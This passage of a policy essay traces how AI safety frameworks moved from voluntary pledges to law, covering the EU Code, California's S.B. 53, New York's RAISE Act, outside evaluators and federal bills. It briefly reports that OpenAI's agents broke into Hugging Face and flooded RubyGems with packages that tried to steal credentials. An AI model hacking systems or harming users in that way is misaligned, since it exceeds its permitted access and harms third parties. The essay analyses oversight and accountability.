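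Bodies that include civil society do not necessarily do better. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, spent a decade studying multistakeholder bodies that set standards for companies. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), it examined 40 of them, in fields from timber to the internet. Only about one in eight gave the people whose rights were at stake, or their representatives, a place on the governing body. It also found that many used weak methods to detect abuses and offered victims little chance of a remedy. It concluded that these bodies could help people learn from one another and build trust, but that governments should not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

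Much of this evidence is about how the bodies were designed, and MSI Integrity could not show how companies would have behaved without them. The Partnership also never claimed to be a certification scheme or a court of appeal. It set out to offer something close to learning and trust. Based on MSI Integrity's findings, it was reasonable for Access Now to join for those purposes, but not in the hope of holding companies accountable.

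### How safety frameworks became law

The norm that AI developers publish a frontier safety framework has gone from voluntary promise to law in about two years. This framework is a developer's policy on how it will test its most capable models and limit their dangers. It usually identifies a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the tests that would reveal it. It also lists the safeguards the developer will add before training or releasing a model with that ability.

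| Step | Who wrote it | Civil society's part | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, from September 2023 | Each developer, some with advice from outside evaluators | No right to take part | The company itself |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The Biden administration and seven companies | No formal seat | No dedicated enforcer |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | No formal seat | No dedicated enforcer |
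| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | 13 independent experts appointed by the European Commission | Places in working groups and a chance to comment on drafts | The Commission, through the AI Act |
| California's S.B. 53, September 2025 | State legislators, drawing on an academic report | Helped draft the bill and lobbied for it | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | State legislators and the governor | Lobbied for it | The attorney general and a new state office |

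In the 2023 White House commitments, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two others agreed to test their models before release and report publicly on the models' limits, but not to publish a full safety framework. Anthropic published the first prominent one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

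The Seoul commitments turned the practice into a shared promise. Companies agreed to publish a framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these documents by the Washington think tank CSIS, says 20 companies signed and that the text probably came out of negotiations with them. At least one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed, so two governments had brought in the kind of company that the Partnership lost when Baidu left. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted only 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, and the other eight faced no penalty.

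The European Union was the first to attach a penalty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and the Code of Practice explains how to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Signatories can also expect "increased trust". Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still obey the Act, which carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

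Civil society had a real but unequal part in drafting the Code. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the experts who wrote it published several drafts for comment. They also held separate workshops for model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access. The Code's requirement for outside evaluation was a compromise. According to CSIS, signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Companies complained that even this went beyond the Act.

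### California and New York

California legislators began with a much stricter proposal, S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against it, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked three academic leaders for advice. Their team's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that companies disclose more, that outsiders be able to check their claims, and that the state collect reports of harm.

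Senator Scott Wiener, who had written S.B. 1047, used these recommendations to expand a new bill, according to his office's July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A lawyer from Encode, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, also worked on the bill. The July version required outside audits, but legislators later removed that requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

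The final law, S.B. 53, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They mostly decide for themselves what to commit to in the framework, but breaking those commitments can now be illegal. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any of these companies, so bad publicity would probably cost them more than a single fine.

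New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Before it took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. By then the bill had also lost its requirement for outside audits and its protections for whistleblowers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The attorney general can sue, but private citizens and non-profits cannot, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

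Illinois kept the audits in S.B. 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that it is the only American law that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. So the voluntary frameworks helped produce binding rules. Legislators had a working model to copy, and companies could hardly call a duty impossible when they were already carrying it out. But the frameworks also affected how much the laws demanded, because legislators found it relatively easy to make companies publish and follow their own policies, and much harder to require what the companies had not volunteered, such as audits.

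*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends this as the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly argues that companies know most about managing the risks, so they should design the practices while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. The argument is good as long as the government can check those claims.

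### Did companies keep their promises?

Before these laws took effect, compliance with the voluntary versions was patchy. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Those low scores may exaggerate the problem, since a company can guard its weights well and say little about how.

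Companies scored no better on the Seoul commitments. CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, so they may grade harshly, but Wang and colleagues, who were academic researchers, also found large gaps.

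The first serious test of the laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that S.B. 53 did not apply. This is mainly because of how the law defines a reportable incident. According to LawAI, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the general category for catastrophes starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception clearly makes a catastrophe more likely, which is hard to judge.

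OpenAI did report the break-in to the Commission. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage, but the Code, which OpenAI had signed, explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code, a voluntary document written with civil society's participation, went further than the text of the law. But it did not make reporting reliable. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report that incident.

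The Hugging Face incident, a public failure, did more to win support in California for a stricter duty than the companies' earlier commitments had. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. A state executive order has since called for a new definition of reportable incidents that would cover cases like this one.

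S.B. 53 may also have turned one broken promise into an offence. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of not doing so for its latest releases. Under the Seoul commitments alone, the accusation would have had no legal consequences, but now the attorney general can investigate. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. OpenAI would be harder to accuse of breaking its framework if it had never committed to those assessments. A law that relies on companies' own promises therefore needs minimum requirements, or it will be hardest on the companies that promise most.

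OpenAI has also asked Newsom to treat its signature on the EU Code as compliance with California's requirements, according to The New Republic. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, and it could be sensible if the two sets of duties matched. But California would be relying on European officials to notice any breach.

### The Partnership's part

The Partnership on AI had a small part in this process. In its 2025 annual report, it lists its work on the EU Code among its policy achievements, under the heading "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice". It reports that the Commission approved the Code but does not identify any measure that the Partnership itself proposed or changed. The process had about 1,000 participants, so one organisation's influence is hard to trace, and the Partnership claims more in the heading than it supports in the entry. The Partnership also notes that a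 report by NIST, the US standards agency, cited its work on documenting the effects of AI models. Such a citation could help the Partnership's ideas get into an official standard, but much more would have to happen before they became binding rules.

The Partnership is not known to have influenced S.B. 53 or the RAISE Act. Its 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models covered some of the same topics, but legislators had the companies' frameworks and the California report to work from.

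Some of its Partners were much more influential on their own. The Carnegie Endowment, which joined the Partnership at the same time as Access Now, supplied one of the three leaders of the Californian report. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Canadian research institute Mila, also a Partner, chaired the group that wrote the EU Code's measures on reducing technical risks. Governments chose these people for their expertise and would probably have chosen them without the Partnership. It may have helped some participants get to know one another, but CSIS describes a small circle of academics, companies and non-profits who were already meeting across several of these processes.

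In July 2023, four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum, a body separate from the Partnership and devoted to the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Only companies that develop such models can be members, so civil society groups have no seats. At the launch, the founders praised the Partnership's work and said they would look for ways to support it. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety frameworks, has helped create a research fund of more than $10 million, and in 2025 arranged for members to share information about weaknesses and threats.

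Keeping some of these discussions private makes sense, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But choosing a safety threshold also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and people outside the companies have a stake in that decision. A civil society group's seat in the Partnership is worth less if the companies discuss these decisions in the Forum. Like the Partnership, the Forum depends on its members' willingness to cooperate, so it cannot impose rules on them either.

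### Letting outsiders in

Developers have recently given a few outside evaluators far more access than the Partnership ever had. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

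OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic has given one organisation unusually deep access, while OpenAI has given four organisations narrower access. Several evaluators are less likely to all miss the same problem or all become too friendly with the company. But someone with an employee's access can find things that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope.

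METR soon used this access for an assessment, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR was able to publish these conclusions even though Anthropic may not have liked them. But readers couldn't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

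The Partnership had only public documents to work from in its 2026 review of developers, and none of the four evaluators was on its 2025 list of Partners. A right to look inside a company and publish the results is much closer to the accountability Access Now wanted in 2019, but it belongs to technical specialists rather than human rights groups.

The companies still chose to make these arrangements, and they picked the evaluators. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot choose to end the inspections. The Illinois law shows how a legislature can make outside checks compulsory, though an auditor the company pays may hesitate to offend it.

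### Bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires any of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have turned the three states' approach into a national system and overridden other state AI laws, as Dunne described. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

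Companies have also been drafting bills. In October, Politico published a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and feared that it would forestall stronger regulation. Anthropic had by then opened itself to scrutiny by METR's staff, so even a company that voluntarily accepts close scrutiny may want the law to require less.

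*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by 4 December for regulating the most capable AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What it adds |
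|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

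Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act is the furthest from self-regulation, because the government would both set the standards and do the testing. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. She and her two Democratic colleagues had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which improves the bills' chances, but President Trump would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

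Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but companies would not have to meet most of the act's requirements until December 2028 if the president signed it in June 2027. Until then, Americans would depend on the state laws, the White House accord and the companies' own promises.
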